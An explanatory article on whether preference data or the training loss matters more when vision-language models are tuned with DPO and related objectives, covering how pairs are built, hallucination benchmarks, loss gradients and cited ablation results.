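# Does preference data matter more than the objective when vision-language models are tuned with DPO?

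## How vision-language models are tuned on preference pairs

A vision-language model takes an image and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and writes text in reply. Developers make one by joining an image model to a language model and then training them in stages. Many developers now use preference pairs in a late stage. Each pair contains two answers to the same question about the same image, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training on these pairs makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced for models that handle only text.

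Preference tuning uses preference data (images, questions, answers and labels) and an objective, or loss, which is the formula that training minimises. Researchers have proposed many new versions of both, often in the same paper, so when a tuned model improves, it is hard to tell which of the two caused the improvement.

### The starting model and its errors

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical vision-language model as having three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into a series of vectors. A connection module maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then takes the mapped vectors and the prompt as input and generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending on everything before it.

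Developers first train this assembly on large collections of images with text, mostly from the web. Next comes supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, on prompts that come with a worked answer. For an image $m$, a prompt $x$ and a worked answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, m, y_{<i}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the next token. Minimising it makes the worked answer more probable. This is imitation and nothing else, and the model that comes out of it is the normal starting point for DPO.

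That model hallucinates, meaning it writes things that the image does not support. In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), people checked answers to 146 prompts and found hallucinations in 61.0% of the answers from LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model, and 45.9% of those from GPT-4V, OpenAI's strongest vision model at the time.

Vision-language models hallucinate partly because of their training text. Captions from the web often don't match their pictures, and ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote much of the instruction data from written annotations. Even random cropping, a routine way to vary the training images, can cut out an object that the text mentions. Another cause is the language model, which was trained on text before an image encoder was attached and can rely on which things usually appear together. Yu and colleagues measured this by taking the ten most common objects in a type of scene and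 counting how often models invented them. For living-room objects such as books and chairs, LLaVA-1.5's rate was 25.2% over all test images and 41.8% over images of living rooms.

One argument for preference tuning is that fine-tuning with an imitation loss gives a model examples of good answers but none of answers to avoid, so the model learns only a vague boundary between a sensible guess and an invention. Preference pairs add the missing examples by including a rejected answer.

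### One preference pair

*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier et al., 2024), a study from Apple, includes a very short example of a preference pair. The image shows a jetliner, and the prompt is a question about its colour. The jetliner is blue and red in the chosen answer and white in the rejected one.

Most pairs are longer. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) includes one for a photograph of two men in a small boat, with a request to describe it. In the chosen description, one man is standing and the other is rowing, while the man in a headscarf watches a television on the boat. The rejected description keeps most of the wording but gives the men fishing poles (an invented object), says the standing man is sitting (a wrong attribute), and has both men watching the television (a wrong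 relation). A reader without the photograph could not tell which description was true, and would probably pick the rejected one because fishing poles are more likely than a television on a small boat.

### The DPO loss

DPO grew out of an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers collect people's choices between answers and use them to train a separate reward model that gives any answer a score $r$. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. They then adjust the language model to raise its average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point.

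Rafailov and colleagues built on the fact that this second step has an exact solution. Written with the image included, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x, m) = \frac{1}{Z(x,m)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, m)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,m,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log (\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Nobody can compute $Z$ cheaply, since it is a sum over all possible answers. But it depends only on the prompt and the image, which both answers share, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry model leaves a loss with no reward model in it:

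$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\beta M)\big],$$

where

$$M = \big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,m) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,m)\big] - \big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x,m) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x,m)\big].$$

The symbols are these:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the preference data, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $x$ is the prompt, $m$ the image, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (w and l for "win" and "lose").
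- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x,m)$ is the probability of the whole answer $y$ under the model being tuned, which is the product of its token probabilities.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,m)$ is the probability of the same answer under the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model, normally as it stood before tuning.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer sets in advance.

The margin $M$ is how much more the tuned model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does, measured in log-probability. The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta M)$. At the start of training the two models are identical, so $M = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every pair.

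A higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference policy because each pair's gradient shrinks after a smaller change in the log-probabilities. Suppose tuning has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 4 and lowered that of the rejected one by 6, so that $M = 10$. The loss is then 0.31 with $\beta = 0.1$ and below 0.01 with $\beta = 0.5$. The gradient, which sets the size and direction of each training step, contains the factor $\sigma(-\beta M)$. This factor starts at 0.5 in both cases and has now dropped to 0.27 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.007 with $\beta = 0.5$. Amirloo and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.5, and Yu and colleagues used 0.5.

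DPO measures each answer's probability relative to the reference policy, so an answer that started out improbable can produce a large margin without becoming probable. The loss also falls when both answers lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses proportionally more.

### Four ways of building pairs

In the original DPO recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, developers sample both answers from the reference policy and people pick the better one. Builders of image datasets have mostly used other methods.

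To build *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) ranked answers from a pool of 12 vision-language models. They had at least four randomly drawn models answer each of 82,400 instructions. GPT-4V then rated every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical problems. They paired off the answers to each instruction, took the one with the higher average rating as chosen and threw out ties. On a sample of 200 comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with human annotators 76% of the time, as often as the humans agreed with one another. The method costs only about 0.4 cents an instruction. But the two answers in a pair often come from different models, so they can differ in length and style as well as in accuracy.

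Yu and colleagues wanted to remove that kind of difference. Long answers tend to have separate merits and faults, so annotators struggle to say which is better overall, and even a clear preference doesn't show what the right answer would have been. For RLHF-V, the team took answers from Muffin, the model it meant to tune, and asked people to rewrite only the hallucinated segments. The original became the rejected answer and the corrected version the chosen one. The first release had just 1,400 prompts, and its answers averaged 64 words and between two and three corrections each. Invented or misnamed objects made up 41% of the corrections and wrong positions another 20%.

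POVID, the dataset of Zhou and colleagues, instead starts from a good answer. They drew 17,000 examples from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, which LLaVA's developers had used for instruction tuning, and treated the existing answers as chosen. GPT-4V then corrupted each one to make the rejected answer, for example by adding fishing poles to the description of a boat. Zhou and colleagues argued that when sampled answers are ranked, both may be wrong, and that a model learns little about an image from comparing two wrong answers. In a second stage, the model being tuned produces more rejected answers during training from a noisy copy of the image.

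The remaining approach ranks the model's own answers. In *RLAIF-V* (2024), the model produces several candidate answers to one prompt, and an openly available model splits each answer into single claims and scores every claim for trustworthiness. Those scores determine which answer is chosen. The process repeats, with new feedback collected at intervals as the model changes. Yang and colleagues point out that both answers in such a pair come from the model being tuned. This makes the data on-policy in the most basic sense, though researchers use the term in more than one way. It also means that both answers can contain the same mistake, which the pair then does nothing to correct.

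### What the benchmarks measure

Six benchmarks appear often in this literature. The first four mainly measure hallucination, and the last two how useful or capable the model is.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | Correct answers to yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image | Higher |
| MMHal-Bench | GPT-4's score for answers to 96 questions, judged against a human answer and a list of objects in the image | Higher |
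| AMBER | Rate of hallucination in the model's answers | Lower |
| Object HalBench | Rate of invented objects in detailed descriptions of photographs, counted per description or per object mentioned | Lower |
| LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild | Helpfulness and completeness of free-form answers | Higher |
| MM-Vet | Knowledge and visual reasoning | Higher |

A few papers instead report a hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, where lower is better. Yu and colleagues used human judges to measure it because they did not trust GPT-4 to spot hallucinations from text alone.

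### New data, new loss, new model

In the early papers, from 2023 and 2024, researchers tuned models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, such as Muffin, Qwen-VL-Chat and LLaVA-1.5, and often used GPT-4V to write or judge answers. LLaVA-1.5 was still a standard test model in 2025, when Yang and colleagues tuned its 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. In April 2026, *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) described DPO as a common approach for vision-language models, citing InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, two much newer open model families. Yu, Hong and colleagues tuned Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. They sampled answers from that model and had a judge model score each one against a checklist written for the particular question.

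In July 2024, Amirloo and colleagues described an attribution problem that still affects the field. Early studies each introduced a new preference dataset, but they also varied the training method and often the base model. RLHF-V trained Muffin on human corrections, using a version of DPO that gives extra weight to the corrected words. POVID trained LLaVA-1.5 on corrupted answers, with an extra term for the noisy image. Li's group used plain DPO to train Qwen-VL-Chat on rated answers. If one of these models beats another on MMHal-Bench, the score alone cannot show why. The practice continued after 2024, when Yang and colleagues introduced a new way of correcting answers, an added round of fine-tuning and a three-part loss together.

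Some preference-tuning recipes also include training on data without preferences. RLHF-V, for example, includes fine-tuning on VQAv2, a dataset of questions and short answers about images. In their human evaluation, Yu and colleagues found that the full recipe reduced the share of Muffin's answers with a hallucination from 74.7% to 55.5%. Fine-tuning on VQAv2 alone reduced it to 65.1%, half of the full improvement.

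## What the claim says and what would test it

The claim that the data matter more than the objective has at least three readings. The first is that, among the datasets and losses researchers have tried, the choice of dataset changes the scores more than the choice of loss. The second is that when a paper introduces a loss and a dataset together and attributes the gain to the loss, most of that gain comes from the dataset. The third is advice that developers with limited time and money should work on the preference pairs rather than look for a better loss, because this will improve the model more.

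One of these readings can be true while the other is false. Datasets might matter more than losses in general, but the reading about credit would be false for a paper that combined an ordinary dataset with an excellent loss. Testing the reading about credit requires running the old loss on the new data and the new loss on the old data, which authors often leave out.

The advice depends on the money and effort required as well as the effects. GPT-4V's ratings for the whole of VLFeedback would cost around $330. A new loss may need only a few lines of code, but it also needs its own settings. To find good DPO settings, Amirloo and colleagues considered four learning rates, three separate learning rates for the connection module, three training lengths, three batch sizes and four values of $\beta$, which makes 432 combinations. The advice also depends on what data the developer already has, since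 someone with accurate, well-chosen pairs has less to gain from better ones.

The claim began with text-only models. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ranked preference data first and the learning algorithm second among four parts of preference tuning. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method often used in RLHF. They didn't test variants of DPO, because earlier comparisons had found that these performed similarly. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, later varied the data used for DPO and found that the quality of the chosen answers mattered most. That finding doesn't show whether data matter more than the choice of loss.

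Nam and Jeong (2026) have since made the claim about vision-language models. In *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, they wrote that DPO's effectiveness depends largely on the quality of the preference pairs. They used DPO throughout to isolate the effect of their way of building pairs.

### The argument in four premises

Most controlled experiments bear on the reading about size. The argument for it goes like this:

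1. When the data stay fixed, changing the loss moves the scores little.
2. When the loss stays fixed, changing the data moves the scores a lot.
3. The losses in the comparison represent the available losses as well as the datasets represent the available datasets.
4. The differences are larger than measurement error.

It follows that the choice of data matters more than the choice of loss.

Keeping the data fixed means using the same images, prompts, answers, labels and starting model for every loss, but the settings can differ. A value of $\beta$ that suits DPO may be far too high or too low in another formula, so copying DPO's settings may make the alternative look worse than it is.

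Changing the data raises a different problem, because datasets vary in size. The 14 that Ivison and colleagues compared under DPO ranged from 6,949 to 500,000 examples. A much larger dataset did not always lead to a much better score. HelpSteer, with 9,270 examples, led to an average score of 58.0, and HH-RLHF, with 158,530, led to 58.1. But to test whether one way of making pairs is better than another, a developer needs datasets of equal size. When Ivison and colleagues then compared DPO with PPO, they cut the larger datasets to 60,908 examples.

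Experiments that vary the data and experiments that vary the objective also need to use the same model and benchmark. There is no fixed way to convert a two-point change on POPE into a change on MMHal-Bench. And if changing the data has a large effect on a weak model while changing the objective has a small effect on a strong one, that doesn't show that data matters more, because the difference could come from the models.

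Measurement error can make a small effect of the loss impossible to distinguish from zero and make the effect of the data look larger than it is. If 14 datasets were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best and worst scores would still differ by about 3.4 points on average. For two equally good losses, the same error would produce an average gap of about 1.1 points.

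### Main effects and interactions

Suppose a researcher tunes the same model four times, once with each combination of two datasets and two losses, and measures the percentage of answers that contain a hallucination. The numbers in this example are made up.

| Invented hallucination rates (%) | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dataset A | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Dataset B | 20 | 12 | 16 |
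| Average | 25 | 20 | |

A factor's main effect is the difference it makes, averaged over the options for the other factor. Moving from dataset A to dataset B lowers the average rate from 29 to 16, so the main effect of the data is 13 points. Moving from loss 1 to loss 2 lowers the average rate from 25 to 20, a main effect of 5 points, so on these numbers the data matter more.

Loss 2 is better than loss 1 by 2 points on dataset A and by 8 on dataset B. The choice of loss matters four times as much on B as on A, and this dependence on the dataset is called an interaction. A researcher who compared the losses only on dataset A would correctly find that the choice hardly matters there, but that finding would mislead anyone using dataset B.

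The interaction also means there is no single way to divide the credit. Suppose a paper introduces dataset B and loss 2 together and reports an improvement from 30 to 12, or 18 points. If the data are changed first, they account for 10 points and the loss for 8. If the loss is changed first, it accounts for 2 points and the data for 16. Both calculations are correct, but an ablation (a test that adds or removes one component at a time) gives only one of them, so testing the reading about credit requires all four cells of the table.

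Data and objective can interact like this in real results too. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, switching from DPO to PPO lowered the truthfulness score from 68.1 to 60.1 on the Nectar dataset but raised it from 69.3 to 71.5 on UltraFeedback. Averaged over five datasets, PPO scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness, which understates the drop on Nectar and obscures the gain on UltraFeedback.

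### A spread depends on the options

When a factor has more than two options, the simplest measure of its effect is the spread, which is the highest score minus the lowest with everything else held fixed. The spread is easy to misread because one or two extreme scores can change it a lot. Across the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues compared, the average score over six benchmark categories ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, a spread of 9.5 points. The two lowest scores came from datasets built from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote on pairs of answers. Without those two datasets, the spread is 4.8 points.

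The reason is mostly one category, safety. The starting model, an open text model, Tülu 2 13B, scored 91.8 on it. Tuning on the 2023 Chatbot Arena data reduced this to 67.3, and the 2024 data reduced it to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggested that the volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. Whether these drops should count towards the importance of data depends on which datasets a developer would consider. A developer choosing among all public datasets needs to know about the danger, but one who would never have used Chatbot Arena data faces about half the spread.

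The number of options compared also affects the spread in scores, even without measurement error. If scores were random draws from one normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and worst of 14 would be three times that between two. A study with many datasets and few losses will therefore tend to find a larger spread across datasets than across losses, even when both matter equally.

In the five datasets that Ivison and colleagues used to compare DPO with PPO, the choice of data had about four times the effect of the choice of algorithm. Under DPO, the average gap between any two datasets was 2.9 points, while PPO's average advantage over DPO was 0.7. The gap between the best and worst datasets was 6.3 points under both algorithms, which is nine times PPO's advantage, but that ratio overstates the effect of data because it compares the largest gap between datasets with an average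 gap between algorithms.

"The data" also covers many choices. In Nam and Jeong's method, the model being tuned first describes an image, and an image generator makes new pictures from those descriptions. A judge model lists the content that recurs in the original and new pictures, and the tuned model gets this list as a hint when it writes candidate answers. The judge then picks the best and worst candidates as a pair. Changing the image generator moved their average hallucination score between 3.7 and 4.5. Changing how they made the altered pictures, or dropping the hint, moved it between 3.7 and 7.1. Both are changes to the data under plain DPO, but the second range is more than four times as wide as the first.

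Anyone could widen the data spread by adding a dataset with half its labels swapped, or the loss spread by adding a formula that nobody would use. The premise that the options are representative rules out such cases, but there is no agreed list of reasonable datasets or losses. A spread therefore supports a general claim only as far as the options in the study resemble the ones developers consider.

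### Where the data end and the objective begins

The comparison also needs a boundary between the data and the objective. A workable rule is that a change counts as a data change if a developer could get the same training by changing the list of preference pairs and leaving the DPO formula alone. This rule settles many cases, but four common techniques are hard to classify with it.

In online DPO, the current model writes new answers during training and a judge labels them. The formula stays the same and only the pairs change, so under the rule online DPO counts as a change to the data. Amirloo and colleagues list it among alignment methods but also note that it generates preference data. Ivison and colleagues treat PPO, which also learns from new answers, as an algorithm.

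If fresh sampling counts as data, some of PPO's 0.7-point advantage may come from the data, which weakens the evidence that the objective matters. If fresh sampling counts as part of the objective, any gain from online DPO over ordinary DPO is evidence against the claim, even though the formula is the same.

Sampling can even change what the formula does. Pan and colleagues studied a version in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current model writes every rejected answer. For small $\beta$, the factor $\sigma(-\beta M)$ in DPO's gradient is close to one half, which gives

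$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big),$$

leaving the prompt out of the notation. When $y_l$ comes from $\pi_\theta$ itself, the last average is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

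The rejected answers' contribution to the gradient averages to zero, which leaves the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, multiplied by $\beta/2$. A more exact calculation adds a term that keeps the model near the reference policy.

Pan and colleagues checked this on a text model. With chosen answers from UltraFeedback, online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, and fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone scored 35.8. With Open Assistant 2 data, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. These two very different losses give similar results when the current model writes the rejected answers. The similarity depends on that condition, so it can't be assumed for other data.

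**Pairs from a corrupted image.** The second stage of POVID, the method of Zhou and colleagues, adds a rejected answer $\tilde{y}_l$ that the model produces from a noisy copy of the image. Amirloo and colleagues write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, \tilde{y}_l), \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

This is the average of two ordinary DPO losses. DPO already averages over pairs, so a developer could get the same loss by listing every example twice, once with each rejected answer. Apart from how examples are sampled during training, the addition is extra data rather than a new objective.

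Amirloo and colleagues took this formula from POVID's public code. The POVID paper instead combines the log-probabilities of the two rejected answers in a weighted sum inside a single loss. Since $\log\sigma$ is not linear, ordinary pairs can't in general reproduce the paper's version, so it counts as a change of objective, while the code's version counts as a change of data.

A related loss, mDPO, compares the probability of one answer given the intact image with its probability given a corrupted one. Ordinary DPO compares two answers given the same image, so mDPO needs a new formula, and its gains count as gains from changing the objective. One could instead count the corrupted image as new data, but then nearly every loss designed for images would be a data method, and the claim that data matters more would be very hard to refute.

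**Weighting pairs by difficulty.** Some methods multiply each pair's loss by a weight $w_i$, so that the model learns more from hard pairs or from easy ones. If the developer sets the weights before training, this is a change to the data, because it is equivalent on average to drawing pair $i$ with a probability proportional to $w_i$.

Weights that depend on the current model are harder to classify as data or objective. Any loss that depends on a pair only through its margin can be written $f(M)$, and its gradient is $f'(M)\,\nabla_\theta M$. For a given pair, the gradients of two such losses lie along the same line and differ only in size and sometimes in sign. In that sense, plain DPO already weights its pairs, through the factor $\sigma(-\beta M)$. If all weighting counted as data, no difference between these losses would count as objective, and the claim would be true by definition. It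 is more useful to count weights fixed in advance as data and weights that change with the margin as part of the objective, so that gains from the second kind count against the claim.

In OPA-DPO, Yang and colleagues fine-tune the model on the chosen answers before applying a preference loss. Nam and Jeong classify the method as a way of sampling preference data, but the added stage has its own imitation loss and changes the model DPO starts from. It normally changes the reference policy too, so the same pair of answers has a different margin afterwards. Editing the list of pairs or applying a new preference formula to the original model would not have the same effect.

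It is better to treat the starting model as a third factor and compare only runs that share it. Counting this stage of extra training as data would credit the data with the effects of that training, and counting it as part of the objective would overstate the effect of the loss.

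## Changing the loss while the data stay fixed

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) are similar to DPO. All three losses can be written as functions of the margin $M$, and at the start of training they move the model in the same direction. Other losses differ more from DPO because they drop the reference policy, score answers one at a time or add an imitation term. These losses produce the largest differences in the experiments below.

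### Three functions of one margin

For a single preference pair, the three losses are

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta M), \qquad \ell_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(M - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{SLiC}} = \max(0,\; 1-\beta M),$$

where $\tau$ is IPO's counterpart to $\beta$. The first two follow Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization*, and the SLiC formula follows a survey of losses for text models, Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*.

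DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin $M$ grows and never reaches zero. If training treats every label as certain, the best margin is therefore infinite, which is one reason DPO can overfit. IPO instead uses a parabola with its minimum at a finite target, $M = 1/(2\tau)$. SLiC's loss falls linearly until $M = 1/\beta$ and is flat after that.

The gradient of each loss is $f'(M)\,\nabla_\theta M$, where

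$$\nabla_\theta M = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l).$$

The reference policy drops out because it is frozen. Training moves against the gradient, so $-f'(M)$ gives the strength of the push towards a larger margin:

- For DPO it is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)$.
- For IPO it is $1/\tau - 2M$.
- For SLiC it is $\beta$ while $M$ is below $1/\beta$, and zero above that.

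At $M = 0$, the three weights are $\beta/2$, $1/\tau$ and $\beta$, all positive. Every pair starts at $M = 0$, so each loss weights all the pairs in the first batch equally. The three gradients for that batch therefore point in the same direction and differ only in size.

With $\beta = \tau = 0.1$, IPO's first gradient is 200 times as large as DPO's. That matters less than it seems to, because optimisers such as Adam divide each step by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, and a constant factor mostly cancels. The change in the push as the margin grows doesn't cancel:

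| Margin $M$ | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.050 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.031 | −6 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.012 | −30 | 0 |

At a margin of 20, DPO still pushes the two answers apart, but with about a quarter of its starting strength. SLiC stopped pushing when the margin reached 10. IPO pushes the margin back down towards its target of 5, three times as hard as it pushed upwards at the start.

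These numbers depend on how a developer writes the formula. Raheja and Pochhi give IPO as $(\beta M - 1)^2$, which has the same shape but puts the target at 10 when $\beta$ is 0.1. *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of IPO that averages the log-probabilities over the tokens of each answer. A target of 5 per token corresponds to $M = 500$ for two answers of 100 tokens each. Copying a value of $\tau$ from one paper into another's code can therefore make the target far too large.

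Like DPO, IPO and SLiC can lower the probability of both answers together. Swapping one function of $M$ for another can't fix this, because none of them has a separate term that keeps up the probability of the chosen answer. Afzali and colleagues derived a related result from the ratios $a = \pi_\theta(y_w)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)$ and $b = \pi_\theta(y_l)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$. Since $M = \log a - \log b$, the derivative of the loss is $f'(M)/a$ with respect to $a$ and $-f'(M)/b$ with respect to $b$. In absolute value, the second is $a/b = e^M$ times the first, so at a margin of 5 the loss is about 150 times as sensitive to a small change in $b$ as to an equal change in $a$. They gave the result for DPO and IPO, but the algebra is the same for any function of $M$.

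Afzali and colleagues worked with CLIP, which scores how well an image and a text match. Because their model picks from a fixed list of labels and doesn't write anything, a finding about which loss works best for it wouldn't carry over to a model that writes answers of a hundred tokens, although the formulas do.

### Losses that leave the margin behind

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs no pairs. Each answer simply has a label, desired or undesired. Let $r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ be the answer's score, and let $z$ be $\beta$ times the model's average drift from the reference policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The loss is

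$$\ell_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big(1-\sigma(r(y)-z)\big) & \text{for a desired answer,}\\ \lambda_U\,\big(1-\sigma(z-r(y))\big) & \text{for an undesired one,}\end{cases}$$

with weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ that the developer sets. If $z$ is treated as a constant, the push on an answer has strength $\lambda\beta\,\sigma(r-z)\,\sigma(z-r)$. This is greatest when $r = z$ and fades on both sides, so KTO pushes weakly on answers that the model already handles well and also on those it gets badly wrong. DPO pushes hardest on the pairs with the most negative margins. If those pairs have wrong labels, KTO's behaviour is an advantage. If they are just difficult, KTO learns less from them.

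A developer can still run KTO on a preference dataset by splitting up the pairs. At the start of training, $r$ and $z$ are both zero. With equal weights, the gradients from a pair's two answers then add up to $-(\lambda\beta/4)\,\nabla_\theta M$, which points in the same direction as DPO's gradient. After that the directions differ, because KTO compares each answer with $z$ instead of with the other answer in its pair.

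Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) keeps the pairs but drops the reference policy. Writing $|y|$ for the number of tokens in an answer, it uses

$$\ell_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma(S), \qquad S = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l) - \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is a gap that the chosen answer should have over the rejected one. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{SimPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-S)\left[\frac{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right].$$

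At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same weight, while SimPO gives a small weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. SimPO also divides each answer's gradient by that answer's length, so when the lengths differ, even its first step goes in a different direction from DPO's. This should matter little on data like POVID, where each rejected answer is an edited copy of the chosen one and the lengths should be close. It could matter a good deal on VLFeedback, where the two answers in a pair often come from different models.

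Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) has no reference policy either. It takes the average probability per token, $p(y) = \exp\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y)\big)$, turns it into odds, and adds a comparison of the odds to the ordinary imitation loss on the chosen answer:

$$\ell_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma(O), \qquad O = \log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}.$$

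The comparison contributes the gradient

$$-\lambda\,\sigma(-O)\left[\frac{\nabla_\theta\log p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \frac{\nabla_\theta\log p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right].$$

The imitation term raises the probability of the chosen answer directly, which no function of $M$ does.

### DPO, IPO and SLiC on the same pairs

Amirloo and colleagues tuned one model, LLaVA 1.6-7B, with each of the three margin losses on all 17,000 POVID pairs. Besides the benchmarks already introduced, they used MMHal-V, their version of MMHal-Bench in which the judge can see the image, and TextVQA and GQA, which test short factual answers. They also measured object recall, the share of the objects in an image that the model mentions in a full description. Higher scores are better on every measure.

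| | Untuned | DPO | IPO | SLiC | Spread of the three losses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| POPE | 86.40 | 88.09 | 87.62 | 88.28 | 0.66 |
| MMHal-Bench | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.11 | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| MMHal-V | 2.75 | 3.07 | 3.11 | 3.15 | 0.08 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 80.85 | 78.63 | 82.34 | 81.99 | 3.71 |
| MM-Vet | 43.94 | 40.60 | 43.99 | 41.51 | 3.39 |
| TextVQA | 64.85 | 64.56 | 65.09 | 64.59 | 0.53 |
| GQA | 64.23 | 64.12 | 64.47 | 64.11 | 0.36 |
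| Object recall | 68.13 | 73.48 | 69.81 | 74.32 | 4.51 |

On the hallucination benchmarks, all three losses improve on the untuned model by similar amounts, which fits the premise that the choice of loss has little effect. The results on LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet fit it less well. DPO lowers both scores, while IPO raises the LLaVA-Bench score and leaves the MM-Vet score unchanged. A developer who cared about helpfulness as well as hallucination would have a reason to prefer IPO here. Amirloo and colleagues say that the choice of objective can affect the result, and they don't present the experiment as evidence that losses are interchangeable.

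Amirloo and colleagues tuned the losses more evenly than is usual. Apart from $\beta$, they used the same grid for every loss, with learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$, 3 to 7 passes through the data and batch sizes of 16 to 48. They tried $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for DPO, at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 for IPO, and at 0.02, 0.1 and 0.2 for SLiC. DPO therefore had 432 possible settings and the other two losses had 324 each, which gave DPO more chances to do well. They reported the best result for each method, but when the benchmarks disagree this much, choosing the best run by a different criterion could change how the losses compare.

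IPO's values of $\beta$ are far from the 0.1 of the worked example. In the formula with the target at $1/(2\tau)$, they give a target margin between 0.50 and 0.63, which would keep the model very close to where it started. The scores fit that reading fairly well, since IPO moved POPE and object recall less than DPO did and left MM-Vet within 0.1 of the untuned score. But if the code averaged over tokens, the same settings would allow a much larger change, and the published values don't show which version Apple used. SLiC also fits this explanation poorly, since it moved POPE and recall slightly more than DPO did and still scored 81.99 on LLaVA-Bench.

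DPO gains some of IPO's advantage when it is trained on fewer pairs. When Amirloo and colleagues ran plain DPO on a random 5,000 of the POVID pairs, it scored 81.89 on LLaVA-Bench and 43.39 on MM-Vet, closing more than four-fifths of the gap to IPO on both. POPE stayed at 88.18. DPO on the full set may have trained the model too much, in which case part of the apparent effect of the loss comes from the amount of training.

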